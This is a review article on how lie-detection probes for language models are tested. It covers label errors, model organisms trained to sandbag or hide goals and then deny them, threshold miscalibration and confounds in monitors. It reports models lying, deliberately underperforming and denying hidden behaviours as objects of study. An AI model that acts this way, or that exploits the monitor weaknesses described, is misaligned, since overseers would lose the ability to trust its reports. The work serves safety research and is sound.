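For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) put open-weight models into twelve settings designed to make them lie and collected about 200,000 labelled examples. The original labels came from simple signals, such as whether a model's answer changed under pressure. The researchers read through examples and found these labels unreliable, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge the examples again with access to the correct answers and other background data. About 25% of the labels changed.

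Most of the difference was in sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's opinion against its own belief, and self-sycophancy, where it judges a message differently because the message is presented as its own. For self-sycophancy, 46% of the labels changed. Hopkins and colleagues explain that a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changes an answer at random, towards that opinion or away from it. The original method counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy, including the random ones.

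The 25% figure measures disagreement between two labelling methods, so it is not an error rate for either. Hopkins and colleagues preferred the GPT-5 labels because these were often closer to their own judgement, but the check was small. Khullar labelled ten examples in each of six categories and five in a seventh. GPT-5's labels matched hers on all ten sycophancy examples, eight of the ten factual lies from MASK and six of the ten from games. Eight matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Self-sycophancy was not among the seven categories.

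The judge was also instructed to count omissions, exaggerations and misleading but true statements as lies, and not to infer intent. A probe that detected knowing falsehoods perfectly would therefore fail to match some of the revised labels.

In one of the twelve settings, the models may have been unable to know that they were saying anything false. The prompt contained worked examples with a star next to each correct answer. The researchers then put a star next to a wrong answer. Some models chose it and justified the choice with arguments about the subject, without mentioning the star. This is labeled as a lie about how the model reached its answer. But Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the process that writes the explanation may have no information about why the model chose the answer, in which case the explanation would be a sincere guess. They say they find it difficult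 to trust even their best labels.

Cooney and colleagues audited Harm Pressure, a dataset from the Liars' Bench collection of tests for lie detectors. It uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous science. If a model answers correctly when the question looks harmless but wrongly when the user seems to have a harmful purpose, the dataset counts the wrong answer as a lie. The auditors checked the official answers using a second model, trained not to refuse requests. Among replies from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the second model disagreed with the official answer for 13% of those labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies.

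This does not mean that 34% of the lies are mislabelled, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. A model can believe a wrong official answer and then lie about it. But some of the disputed questions may have several defensible answers, and a model that switches between them may be unsure rather than lying. The AI auditor can also be wrong, although spot checks by hand found a similarly high error rate in the underlying questions. Cooney and colleagues are uncertain how much this affects detector scores. Their audit of another group's separately generated version of the dataset found no clear errors, only 15 questions that might be ambiguous.

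Smith and colleagues had found a different problem in an earlier version of Harm Pressure. The user demanded a single letter and said that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. A model that wanted to deceive the user would probably not say so, unless it was bad at deceiving.

### Do model organisms believe what they deny?

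Deception labels for model organisms can be wrong even though researchers choose the hidden behaviour themselves. A model trained to act in some way and deny it may not know that it acts that way, so its denial may not be a lie. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

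For three families of models, the developers had checked only the behaviour. Password-locked models perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. AuditBench covers fourteen hidden behaviours. The third family was built for auditing games about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. Its developers wrote that the models probably do not think of themselves as sandbagging.

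Three other families came with more evidence. In one, the organism gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data. Cooney and colleagues accept that this is better than checking behaviour alone, but say it is still hard to rule out that the organism has only learned to link inputs to outputs, without holding any belief.

The strongest evidence was for Gender Secret, a family of organisms trained to assume that the user is a man or a woman and to deny knowing. Cooney and colleagues tested the belief with new tasks in which gender matters but nobody asks about it. In one, the user wants a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, and the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. An earlier organism trained to believe that its user was female still assumed a man in 23% of cases, and another trained to believe that its user was male assumed a man in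 49%. The researchers' own versions assumed the trained gender in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on another. Even a firm belief may not show in every answer, because some of the tasks can be completed without it.

This makes poor probe results on older organisms hard to interpret. If an organism has learned to say "I have no hidden goal" as a reflex, the statement is not a lie and a probe should not flag it, but the test would count that as a miss. Good results are also ambiguous, because the probe may be detecting some other effect of the training.

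Asking the organisms does not settle the matter, because Llama 3.3 70B, the base model for many of them, confesses to things it does not do. When Cooney and colleagues asked the version with no added training about four hidden behaviours from AuditBench, it confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

### Proving a belief is already lie detection

Researchers can test a probe only on lies they have already caught in some other way, such as through the chain of thought, behaviour on other tasks or activations. Any other lie is either missing from the test set or labelled "honest".

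The effect on a probe's true-positive rate can be written down. Let L mean that a statement is a lie, F that the probe flags it and V that the researchers can verify the belief behind it. Then

P(F | L) = P(F | L, V) · P(V | L) + P(F | L, not V) · P(not V | L)

The test set measures only P(F | L, V), the share of verifiable lies that the probe flags. This figure is higher than the true-positive rate for all lies if verifiable lies are easier for probes to detect, and matches it if verifiability is unrelated to how easily probes detect a lie. Cooney and colleagues say this relationship needs further research, because it is not known how far lies that are detectable by one method are also detectable by others.

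For their own model organisms, they kept only replies whose chain of thought showed clear signs of the hidden belief, then tested a judge that reads the chain of thought. They acknowledge that this favours the judge by construction. The probes they tested do not read those tokens when scoring a reply, so the selection would help the probes less directly, if at all.

Hollinsworth and colleagues have since questioned the label for one of these organisms, the Maths Sandbagger. It deliberately gives wrong answers to maths questions in English, and it reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. Their probe did badly when the organism denied having this goal. After further tests, they argued that the organism may not believe it has the goal when someone asks about it, so the probe could be right and the label wrong. This is plausible because the earlier evidence comes from conversations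 that contain a maths problem, and a second method of reading activations gave their argument some independent support. But if researchers question a label only when it conflicts with their probe's output, their corrections will tend to favour the probe. It would be safer to settle the labels before anyone runs the probe.

### Labels that need only the transcript

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty in their training data by choosing statements that a reader can check. They call a knowing falsehood contextual if the conversation contains clear evidence against it. In one of their negotiation games, the seller knows from private instructions that a laptop is worn from heavy use. If the seller tells the buyer that it has no defects, a reader can label the statement from the transcript alone. They treat contradictions of well-known facts in nearly the same way, since any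 competent model should know those facts. They call all other knowing falsehoods introspective, including denials of a hidden goal, because labelling them requires knowledge about the particular model.

They estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their dataset are wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. They had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read random samples from each of the 28 groups of data and compared its verdicts with the stored labels.

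Other researchers can check contextual labels without access to the model, and they can use the same transcripts to train probes for many models. Contextual labels are also sensible in the Qwen case. If the system prompt states that the model is Qwen, "I am Qwen" agrees with the context and would not count as a falsehood.

The 0.74% figure measures only agreement with another AI model, Fable, under a fixed set of rules, so it misses any error that the labels and Fable share. Under one rule, a role or instruction never makes a false assertion truthful. A Werewolf player who falsely claims to be a villager has therefore told a falsehood, and so has a model that makes a false assertion while playing a part in a scenario from MASK, another source of the data. This rule labels false assertions consistently, but it counts role-played falsehoods by definition and gives no evidence that they resemble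 the lies of a model with its own hidden aim.

The estimate also applies only to rows that survived earlier filtering. The researchers began with 455,899 candidates, and their label filter removed more than half. Because of this filtering, and because the definitions differ, the 0.74% is not comparable with the 25% of labels that changed in the study by Hopkins and colleagues.

A more basic limit is that success on contextual falsehoods cannot show that a probe detects what the model believes, because a good reader of text could also identify those falsehoods from the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues recognise this and test probes separately on introspective falsehoods (a later section covers the scores). To label those tests, they need evidence of what the model believes, from neutral questions or from its training, so they again face the problems that contextual labels avoided.

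### What happens when uncertain cases are dropped

Researchers often remove examples with doubtful labels. Arp and colleagues accept this for training data but say that uncertain cases must stay in the test data. Those cases will occur in deployment, so a test without them has a sampling bias. Removing them is also data snooping, because the selection uses information unavailable in deployment. Their example is a malware dataset that leaves out apps flagged by too few antivirus scanners. This practice is hard to avoid, and in their own comparison of app stores, every malicious app had been flagged by at least ten scanners.

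This objection applies to the introspective tests but not to the filtering of the 455,899 candidates, which mostly affects training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a judge score answers on politically sensitive subjects from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and they used only those that scored above 90 or below 10. In another test, they kept a question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral attempts. For denials of hidden goals, they kept lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and honest denials that it did not flag. Cooney and colleagues similarly removed replies whose chain of thought showed no clear belief.

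An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a test set has 100 lies and 100 honest replies, and 40 of each are hard to label. Suppose also that the probe's threshold is fixed and, for now, that we know the true labels.

| | Lies flagged | Honest replies flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases only | 57 of 60 (95%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 95% |
| Uncertain cases only | 22 of 40 (55%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 60% |
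| All cases | 79 of 100 (79%) | 17 of 100 (17%) | 81% |

Dropping the uncertain cases raises balanced accuracy from 81% to 95% without changing the probe. It also makes the measured false-positive rate less than a third of the real one. The gain depends on the uncertain cases being harder for the probe as well as for the labeller. This seems likely when the doubt comes from a half-true answer or a weakly held belief, but it may not always be the case.

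Nobody knows the true labels of the 80 uncertain replies, and guessing them would put errors back into the test. Researchers can instead report how the score depends on those labels. The probe flagged 36 of these replies and did not flag the other 44. Its balanced accuracy on the whole set would be 97% if all 80 decisions were right and 57% if all were wrong. That range is too wide to help an operator much, but it shows how much the 95% score depends on leaving those replies out.

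Clear cases alone are still suitable for some questions, such as whether a probe can ever distinguish two identical answers by what the model believes. Testing this requires labels that researchers can trust, and a few hundred clear examples may be enough. An estimate of how many lies the probe would catch in use must also include unclear cases.

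## Held-out tests on prompted lies

Most of the evidence for deception probes comes from held-out tests on prompted lies. Researchers train a probe on one set of prompts that call for honesty or deception, then score it on replies left out of training, usually to prompts that call for lying in some other way. This rules out the crudest form of data snooping, testing a classifier on its own training examples. The test is stronger evidence when the test lies differ more from the training data and when nobody looked at the test scores while choosing the probe's settings.

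### The Goldowsky-Dill probe

The best-known test of this kind is in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which is also the source of the training recipe described earlier. Their probe reads layer 22 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The training data came from a public collection of true and false statements. The honest instruction was "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other instruction replaced "honest" with "dishonest".

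Later papers describe the recipe in slightly different ways. For the opposite adjective in the instruction pair, Natarajan and colleagues give "deceptive", while *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives "dishonest". Cooney and colleagues drop the last five words of each statement, rather than the last five tokens, and train only on the five tokens before them. The choice of tokens probably matters little, but the wording could matter more, since the instruction pair explained most of the variation among Natarajan and colleagues' 2,000 probes. Scores for "the Goldowsky-Dill probe" in different papers may therefore come from slightly different probes.

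The test lies differ greatly from the training statements. In the insider trading scenario, the model acts as a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can confess or lie. In the role-playing set, each short scene gives a character a reason to deceive someone. In the sandbagging set, the model answers multiple-choice questions wrongly on purpose. Llama wrote the test replies, so the test was on-policy although the training was not. The released data contain 80 honest and 91 deceptive replies for insider trading, 84 and 203 for role-playing, and 512 and 420 for sandbagging.

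Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Smith and colleagues question whether the insider trading replies are deception at all, since the model may interpret the scenario as an instruction to role-play. If the labels are right, though, the result is impressive for a probe trained only on half-finished statements about topics such as whales. The probe can't have succeeded by memorising topics or phrases from its training data.

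A random split of a single dataset is a much easier test. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested them on the remaining 20%. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. When they trained on the default instruction pair and tested on the same ten datasets, the average AUROC was 0.689. A near-perfect score on a random split is weak evidence that a probe detects deception, because almost any regularity in a dataset will appear in both parts. The low average on Gemma also means that the high scores on Llama do not carry over to every model and every set of prompted lies, though this comparison changes both the model and the lies.

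### A threshold taken from the wrong scores

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary Alpaca replies and, according to Cooney and colleagues, reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies. Using harmless text from outside the deception tests was sensible because it keeps the threshold independent of the test labels. The 84 honest test replies would also have been too few to set a 1% rate, since a single false alarm among them is a rate of 1.2%.

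Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published performance only by copying what they call an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which sets the threshold described earlier from pooled token scores instead of reply averages. Correcting it lowered the true-positive rate on the role-playing set from 96% to 73.2%. They give no corrected rate for the insider trading or sandbagging sets.

The threshold based on tokens was surprisingly too lenient. Averages usually vary less than the scores that go into them, so the top 1% of tokens should start at a higher score than the top 1% of replies, making the threshold too strict and catching fewer lies. Cooney and colleagues do not explain the result. One possibility is that some harmless replies were short and scored high throughout. Such a reply adds only a few tokens to the pool, but it counts as much as any other when the percentile is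 over replies.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless replies:

- 980 are long, with 100 tokens each. In every one, 98 tokens score 0 and two score 1, so the average is 0.02.
- 20 are short, with five tokens each. Their averages are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and so on up to 3.0, and all the tokens within a reply have the same score.

The pool has 98,100 tokens, of which only 100 come from short replies. About 2% of the tokens score exactly 1.0, so the 99th percentile of token scores is 1.0. The 99th percentile of reply averages is 2.0, because ten of the 1,000 replies have higher averages. Suppose that, of 100 deceptive replies, 70 have averages above 2.0, 25 have averages between 1.0 and 2.0, and five have averages below 1.0.

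| Threshold | Value | Harmless replies flagged | Deceptive replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile of pooled tokens | 1.0 | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 95 of 100 |
| 99th percentile of reply averages | 2.0 | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 70 of 100 |

The probe is the same in both rows. The pooled threshold catches more lies only because it allows twice as many false alarms as intended. Without the 20 short replies, the pooled threshold would be too high instead of too low. It would still be 1.0, but every harmless reply would average 0.02, so the probe would miss any lie that scored between 0.02 and 1.0, and the higher threshold would not prevent any false alarms.

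By the same logic, the original threshold must have been lower than intended, so the 96% probably came with a false-positive rate above 1% on Alpaca. The threshold doesn't affect the AUROCs, so the probe may still rank role-played lies above honest replies very well while missing more than a quarter of the lies at the intended threshold.

This was strictly a calibration mistake rather than biased parameter selection, because the Alpaca replies were not part of the deception test. But it shows how much a headline figure can depend on one line of code. According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the threshold is very unstable and that a small change, such as using a different layer, can greatly alter the true-positive rate. They do not appear to have published a reply to the correction. Cooney and colleagues thank one of the four, Bilal Chughtai,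 for discussions and feedback, but this does not establish whether he agrees with the correction.

Cooney and colleagues also tested the same kind of probe more broadly, with the threshold set correctly. Their Varied Deception set contains about 5,000 replies to trivia questions, produced under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 open-weight models, with a new probe for each, the median balanced accuracy was 0.84, with a range of 0.64 to 0.95. A probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 that flagged 1% of the honest replies would catch 69% of the lies. Probes tended to do better on more capable models. These results are useful for prompted lying but well short of 96%.

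### Accuracy by model size, and the many directions

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested probes on longer pieces of reasoning. They asked six models to argue for either a right or a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as business ethics, philosophy and nutrition. Four were ordinary Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two were DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion. They then applied a logistic regression to the activations at the final token of each argument.

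Accuracy was close to chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter models, about 70% to 80% for the larger ordinary models, and above 90% for the larger DeepSeek model. Within each model, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through, and then declined slightly.

Label noise, rather than what the activations contain, may explain part of the size trend. Small models were worse at following the instruction to argue for a wrong answer. An evaluator classed 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that failed their checks, but any faulty arguments the checks missed would make a small model's labels noisier and its probe look worse.

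They also counted how many separate directions in the activations carry the signal. After training a probe with weight vector w, they removed its direction from every activation vector h,

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w,

so that the same probe would give every example the same score. They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until accuracy reached chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for the largest Qwen and DeepSeek models.

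Boxo and colleagues present this as one of two checks that their probes detect deception and not some correlated feature. It shows that the signal is spread widely and that a probe's weight vector is only one of many that would work, not a unique deception direction. But it doesn't rule out a correlated feature. Arguments for wrong answers may differ from arguments for right ones in confidence, vocabulary or plausibility, and each of those differences could produce several directions. They acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception, and that their explicit prompts heavily influence the result.

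### Choosing settings with the test scores in view

Every probe needs a layer, a rule for combining tokens and a threshold, and some need a follow-up question. If researchers try many combinations on the test set and report the best, the score will be too high even if each measurement is fair. Arp and colleagues call this pitfall biased parameter selection.

The bias is larger when the test is noisier. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each is measured on 100 lies and 100 honest replies. The standard error of each measurement is then about 0.03. The largest of 16 independent normal errors is on average 1.77 standard errors above zero, so the highest measured AUROC will be about 0.855. In practice, researchers score all the probes on the same replies, which makes the probes' errors correlated and the bias smaller.

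Natarajan and colleagues report results with and without using the test results to choose a probe. They trained probes on instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, along with other wordings. When they chose a single probe using 150 validation replies, its average AUROC was 0.032 higher than the default probe's. When they instead chose the best deception-type probe for each test dataset after seeing the results, the gain was 0.108, which they label an after-the-fact ceiling.

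Luck may not explain most of the difference, because the second method also allows a different probe for each dataset. To test this, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. So there are real differences between the probes, but more than half the time the probe that seemed best was not the best on new data from the same source. Even the 0.032 benefits somewhat from the test datasets, because the validation replies came from three of the ten.

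*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of how the choice of layer affects probe scores, though it studies models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the model's final output only because the layer was chosen on test data. The effect could be larger or smaller for deception probes, but it could easily occur with small test sets like the insider trading one.

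The usual remedy is to choose the layer on training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four-fifths of the training data and scoring on the remaining fifth, in rotation. It then picks the earliest of the layers with the highest AUROC, without using the evaluation sets.

This remedy works badly for the Goldowsky-Dill probe. When *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* used held-out training data to choose the probe's layer, the result was layer 4, probably because the training task is too easy. The two classes differ in one word of the instruction, and a very early layer may already carry that word's influence. The paper instead used layer 22, which did best on a set of deceptive role-playing data, and describes this choice as consistent with the original procedure. Goldowsky-Dill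 and colleagues apparently used the same role-playing data as a test. If they also used it to choose their layer, their role-playing score is biased upwards by an unknown amount, but their insider trading and sandbagging scores are not directly affected.

A better solution is a third set of lies, used only for tuning. Cooney and colleagues generated 3,000 extra replies, with different trivia questions and 20 prompts that do not appear in the test, and used them to choose the layer, the type of classifier and its other settings. Because the tuning lies are the same general kind as the test lies, the scores are fair for prompted lying about trivia, but comparing them with scores on other kinds of test would favor the trivia scores.

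Researchers pay less attention to the rule for combining tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average over a reply, whereas Boxo and colleagues read only the final token because averaging lowered performance on their data. Each choice may suit its dataset, but researchers who choose by comparing scores on the same data they report results for are tuning on the test set.

The wording of a follow-up question can also make a large difference. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on AI agents, the AUROC varied by up to 0.33 between questions on the smallest Qwen model, but by no more than 0.06 on Qwen models with at least nine billion parameters. They used a more specific question in one of their two test environments because vaguer ones caused false positives in its long episodes. They also set all alarm thresholds, including those for the competing monitors, on the harmless steps of the test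 itself. An operator would need labelled data from deployment to do the same.

Cooney and colleagues compared three question wordings on Varied Deception. "Did you lie?", which they used in their main results, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, and the questions about honesty and truthfulness each had 0.79. Choosing the best wording would therefore bias the median only slightly, but the choice matters more for individual models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the three scores were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.78, so someone who tested only that model and reported the best wording could overstate how well the method works.

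### Why success on one prompted lie might extend to another

If the probe's settings were chosen on other data, a good held-out score establishes that a weighted sum of activations can separate the honest and deceptive replies in the situation tested. This is a real finding about the model because it could have been false. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that is just a huge table of stored responses. Some of the responses could be lies, but the table's internals would have no pattern that a classifier could learn from some lies and use to find others.

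For a probe to work beyond its training data, different lies must have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues expect by default that simpler kinds of deception each have their own mechanism. The Goldowsky-Dill results are some evidence against this, at least for prompted lies in Llama 3.3 70B, because a probe trained on instructions to pretend also tended to rank deliberately wrong answers and lies about insider trading above honest responses.

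However, in each of these tests something in the prompt tells the model to lie or gives it a reason to, and the model may represent that instruction or reason whether or not it lies. A probe that had learned to detect the instruction or reason, rather than the lie, could score well on all of these tests. It would wrongly flag honest replies to such prompts, but this would be noticeable only if the test set contained enough of those replies.

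## Matched controls and simple baselines

In a matched control, the honest and deceptive examples differ as little as possible in anything but honesty, so a probe that relies on something else loses its advantage. One kind uses honest replies to prompts that invite lying. Researchers can also run a simple baseline, a detector that doesn't use the model's activations. If a program that only counts words scores as well as a probe, the test is no evidence that the probe found anything deeper.

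### A detector that recognised the model

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (ICLR 2026 workshop), Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a natural way to detect sandbagging, where a model gives wrong answers on purpose. They trained classifiers on embeddings of whole passages to separate deceptive from honest text. If that works, the classifiers should also flag sandbagging.

The detector caught 89% of the sandbagging answers (95% interval 82% to 94%) when the honest and deceptive text came from different models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when both came from the same model.

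Lin and colleagues also compared honest text from one model with honest text from another, and the classifiers separated those with high accuracy too. That comparison contained no deception, so the classifiers had learned which model wrote the text. Without it, the 2% might only have meant that the same-model answers were harder to classify.

Arp and colleagues found a similar artifact when their malware detector learned to recognise an app store. Drawing both malicious and benign apps from one store raised its miss rate only from 3.6% to 15.4%, so the detector had also learned a good deal about malware. The embedding detector, by contrast, seems to have learned almost nothing about sandbagging.

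This detector read text, not activations, so the result applies to activation probes only by analogy. A probe usually reads one model's activations, so it can't succeed by identifying which model they came from. But off-policy text can introduce the same confound. If one model writes the honest replies and another writes the lies, the activations of a third model reading both will reflect the difference in style. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against a related shortcut by adding off-policy rows to the training data groups in which models had written their own lies, so that a probe could not use authorship as a clue.

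Lin and colleagues found another confound in trusted monitoring, where a model that the developers trust rates how suspicious an output is. The monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66 between suspicion and correctness. Sandbagging answers are deliberately wrong, so a monitor that simply penalizes wrong answers will appear to detect sandbagging unless it is also tested on honest mistakes.

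*Same Question, Different Lies* describes cross-context consistency, a method of asking a model the same question in several ways. The idea is that deliberate failure is hard to keep up consistently. The method reportedly caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false-positive rate, which suggests that sandbagging leaves a detectable signal.

### What each control excludes

Each control removes particular artifacts and leaves others. No source lists them together for deception probes, so the right-hand column is partly inference.

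| Control | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same model in both classes | Differences in style between models | Differences in prompt or instruction |
| Honest against honest, one set from each source | Nothing by itself, but exposes any difference between the sources | Whether the detector also responds to lies |
| Matched length, format and topic | Those three properties | Anything the researchers did not match |
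| Deliberate errors against honest errors | Wrongness of the answer | Differences in prompt or instruction |
| Same instruction, lies against refusals to lie | Presence of an instruction to lie | Other differences between the replies |
| Shuffled or arbitrary labels | Memorisation and leakage | Any cue that goes with the real labels |
| Matched model fine-tuned on harmless data | General effects of fine-tuning | Effects of training in that particular behaviour |

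The clearest test of matched format comes from work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers look for with the same kind of linear probe. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) pointed out that evaluation prompts usually look like benchmark questions and deployment prompts look like chat, so a probe could learn the format alone. It could also use length, since the benchmark prompts had a median of 248 characters and the chat prompts 113. Devbunova matched the lengths, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the standard way, and then tested it on prompts that paired each format with each context.

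| Share of prompts classified as evaluation | Benchmark questions | Casual evaluation prompts | Casual user requests | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Training on all four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was almost perfect on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on and wrong on nearly everything else. Rewriting user requests in a formal tone while keeping their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was detecting the template rather than the style.

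The bottom row is weaker evidence that a probe can learn the real concept. Each of the four kinds of prompt came from its own source, so a probe that learned to recognise the sources would produce the same results. For example, the casual evaluation prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, while the user requests had been rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.

A later experiment on the same model used more closely matched pairs, in which only a short phrase indicated whether the model faced a test or ordinary use, and each question appeared in both formats. The AUROC was about 0.99 on new questions with familiar phrases. With new phrases and matched formats it fell to about 0.81, against roughly 0.64 for a null band built from random directions, prompt length and format features, so a modest signal remained. That signal depended heavily on the layer, and scores on familiar phrases were a poor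 guide to which layer to use. Layer 24 scored 0.99 on familiar phrases but 0.635 on new ones, no better than the null band, while layer 12 reached 0.898 on new ones.

### Holding the instruction fixed

For the usual deception probe the most obvious artifact is the instruction itself. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how far the training label can drift from the thing it stands for. Suppose researchers use an honest and a deceptive instruction equally often, and the model lies at rates d_honest and d_deceptive under them. Then the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" at the rate

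½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive].

If a model lies 2% of the time under the honest instruction and 70% under the deceptive one (invented figures), a probe that detects only the instruction would be right about lying 84% of the time, assuming equal numbers of responses under each instruction.

Jayabahu also ran a control in which the inserted reply stated nothing that could be true or false, so neither class contained a lie. Probes still separated the two instructions. The truncated statements in the standard training recipe are similar to these replies, so a high score at telling the instructions apart is not evidence that a probe detects lies.

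A direct control is to keep the deceptive instruction and compare replies that obey it with replies that don't. Jayabahu tried this in a game where a model holds a secret value of 0 or 1 and should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. Only two of the five test splits had at least 25 replies of each kind. The probe's AUROCs on those splits were 0.607 and 0.080, so on the second it usually scored honest replies higher than lies. The samples are small and the game is artificial, but a probe that detects lying itself should not produce these results.

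A probe can score far below chance because of its training data, without the model hiding anything from it. In the same game, Jayabahu trained probes to read the secret value using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so the training data cannot show which of the two a probe has learned. With rivals, the two answers are opposites. On a Gemma 9B model that had learned to lie to every rival, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. They also had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt states the secret value outright, so the result shows that the activations still contained the information, not that the model believed it.

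Natarajan and colleagues saw a milder version of this on one part of MASK, where the default probe's AUROC was 0.374. In one scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

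They also trained seven control probes on pairs of instructions about harmless behaviour, such as joking or admitting ignorance. The scores of these probes clustered separately from those of the deception probes. This rules out the possibility that every contrast between two instructions yields the same direction. It doesn't show whether the control probes would do badly as deception detectors, which would be more useful to know.

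Hollinsworth and colleagues built a control of this kind into much of their training data. They took an honest or dishonest answer, asked a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?", and inserted either "Yes" or "No":

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer honest | Honest | Lie |
| Earlier answer dishonest | Lie | Honest |

Because the four cells are balanced, neither the earlier answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label on its own, so a probe has to use the relation between them. The whole dataset is also balanced by label and controlled for length and number of messages.

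Model organisms need a different control, because fine-tuning can change activations in ways unrelated to lying. A probe trained to distinguish an organism from its untouched base model may only detect the fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute used suitable comparison models in an auditing game about sandbagging. Some models learned to underperform and others served as decoys, and either kind could have distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. Hollinsworth and colleagues' pair of organisms with identical denials provides a similar control, since both were fine-tuned.

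### Arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself, whatever the activations contain. They studied probes that label each word's part of speech with one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only solve this task by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

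| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network's extra 0.1 points of accuracy came with a much greater ability to memorise, so its score is weaker evidence about the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to how this one is built. The control task allows each word only one tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control task may therefore be easier than tagging real language, which would distort the comparison.

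A deception probe can have high selectivity, meaning much higher accuracy on the real labels than on random ones, without detecting deception. If different models wrote the honest and deceptive texts, a probe that had learned only which model wrote a text would be highly selective, because randomizing the labels removes their correlation with authorship as well as with lying. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, is therefore too generous for deception probes when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property of interest.

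*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a public set of 400 prompts that researchers use to score evaluation-awareness probes. A classifier that only counts words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. It therefore passes the shuffled-label test without access to any model's activations.

Fully random labels are a weak test of memorisation when every test reply is new, because nothing memorised in training can help. They mainly catch leakage, such as rows duplicated across the training and test sets. To test for a suspected artifact, researchers have to randomise labels in a way that preserves it. For example, they could give each recurring prompt one random label, which would measure how much a probe gains by remembering prompts.

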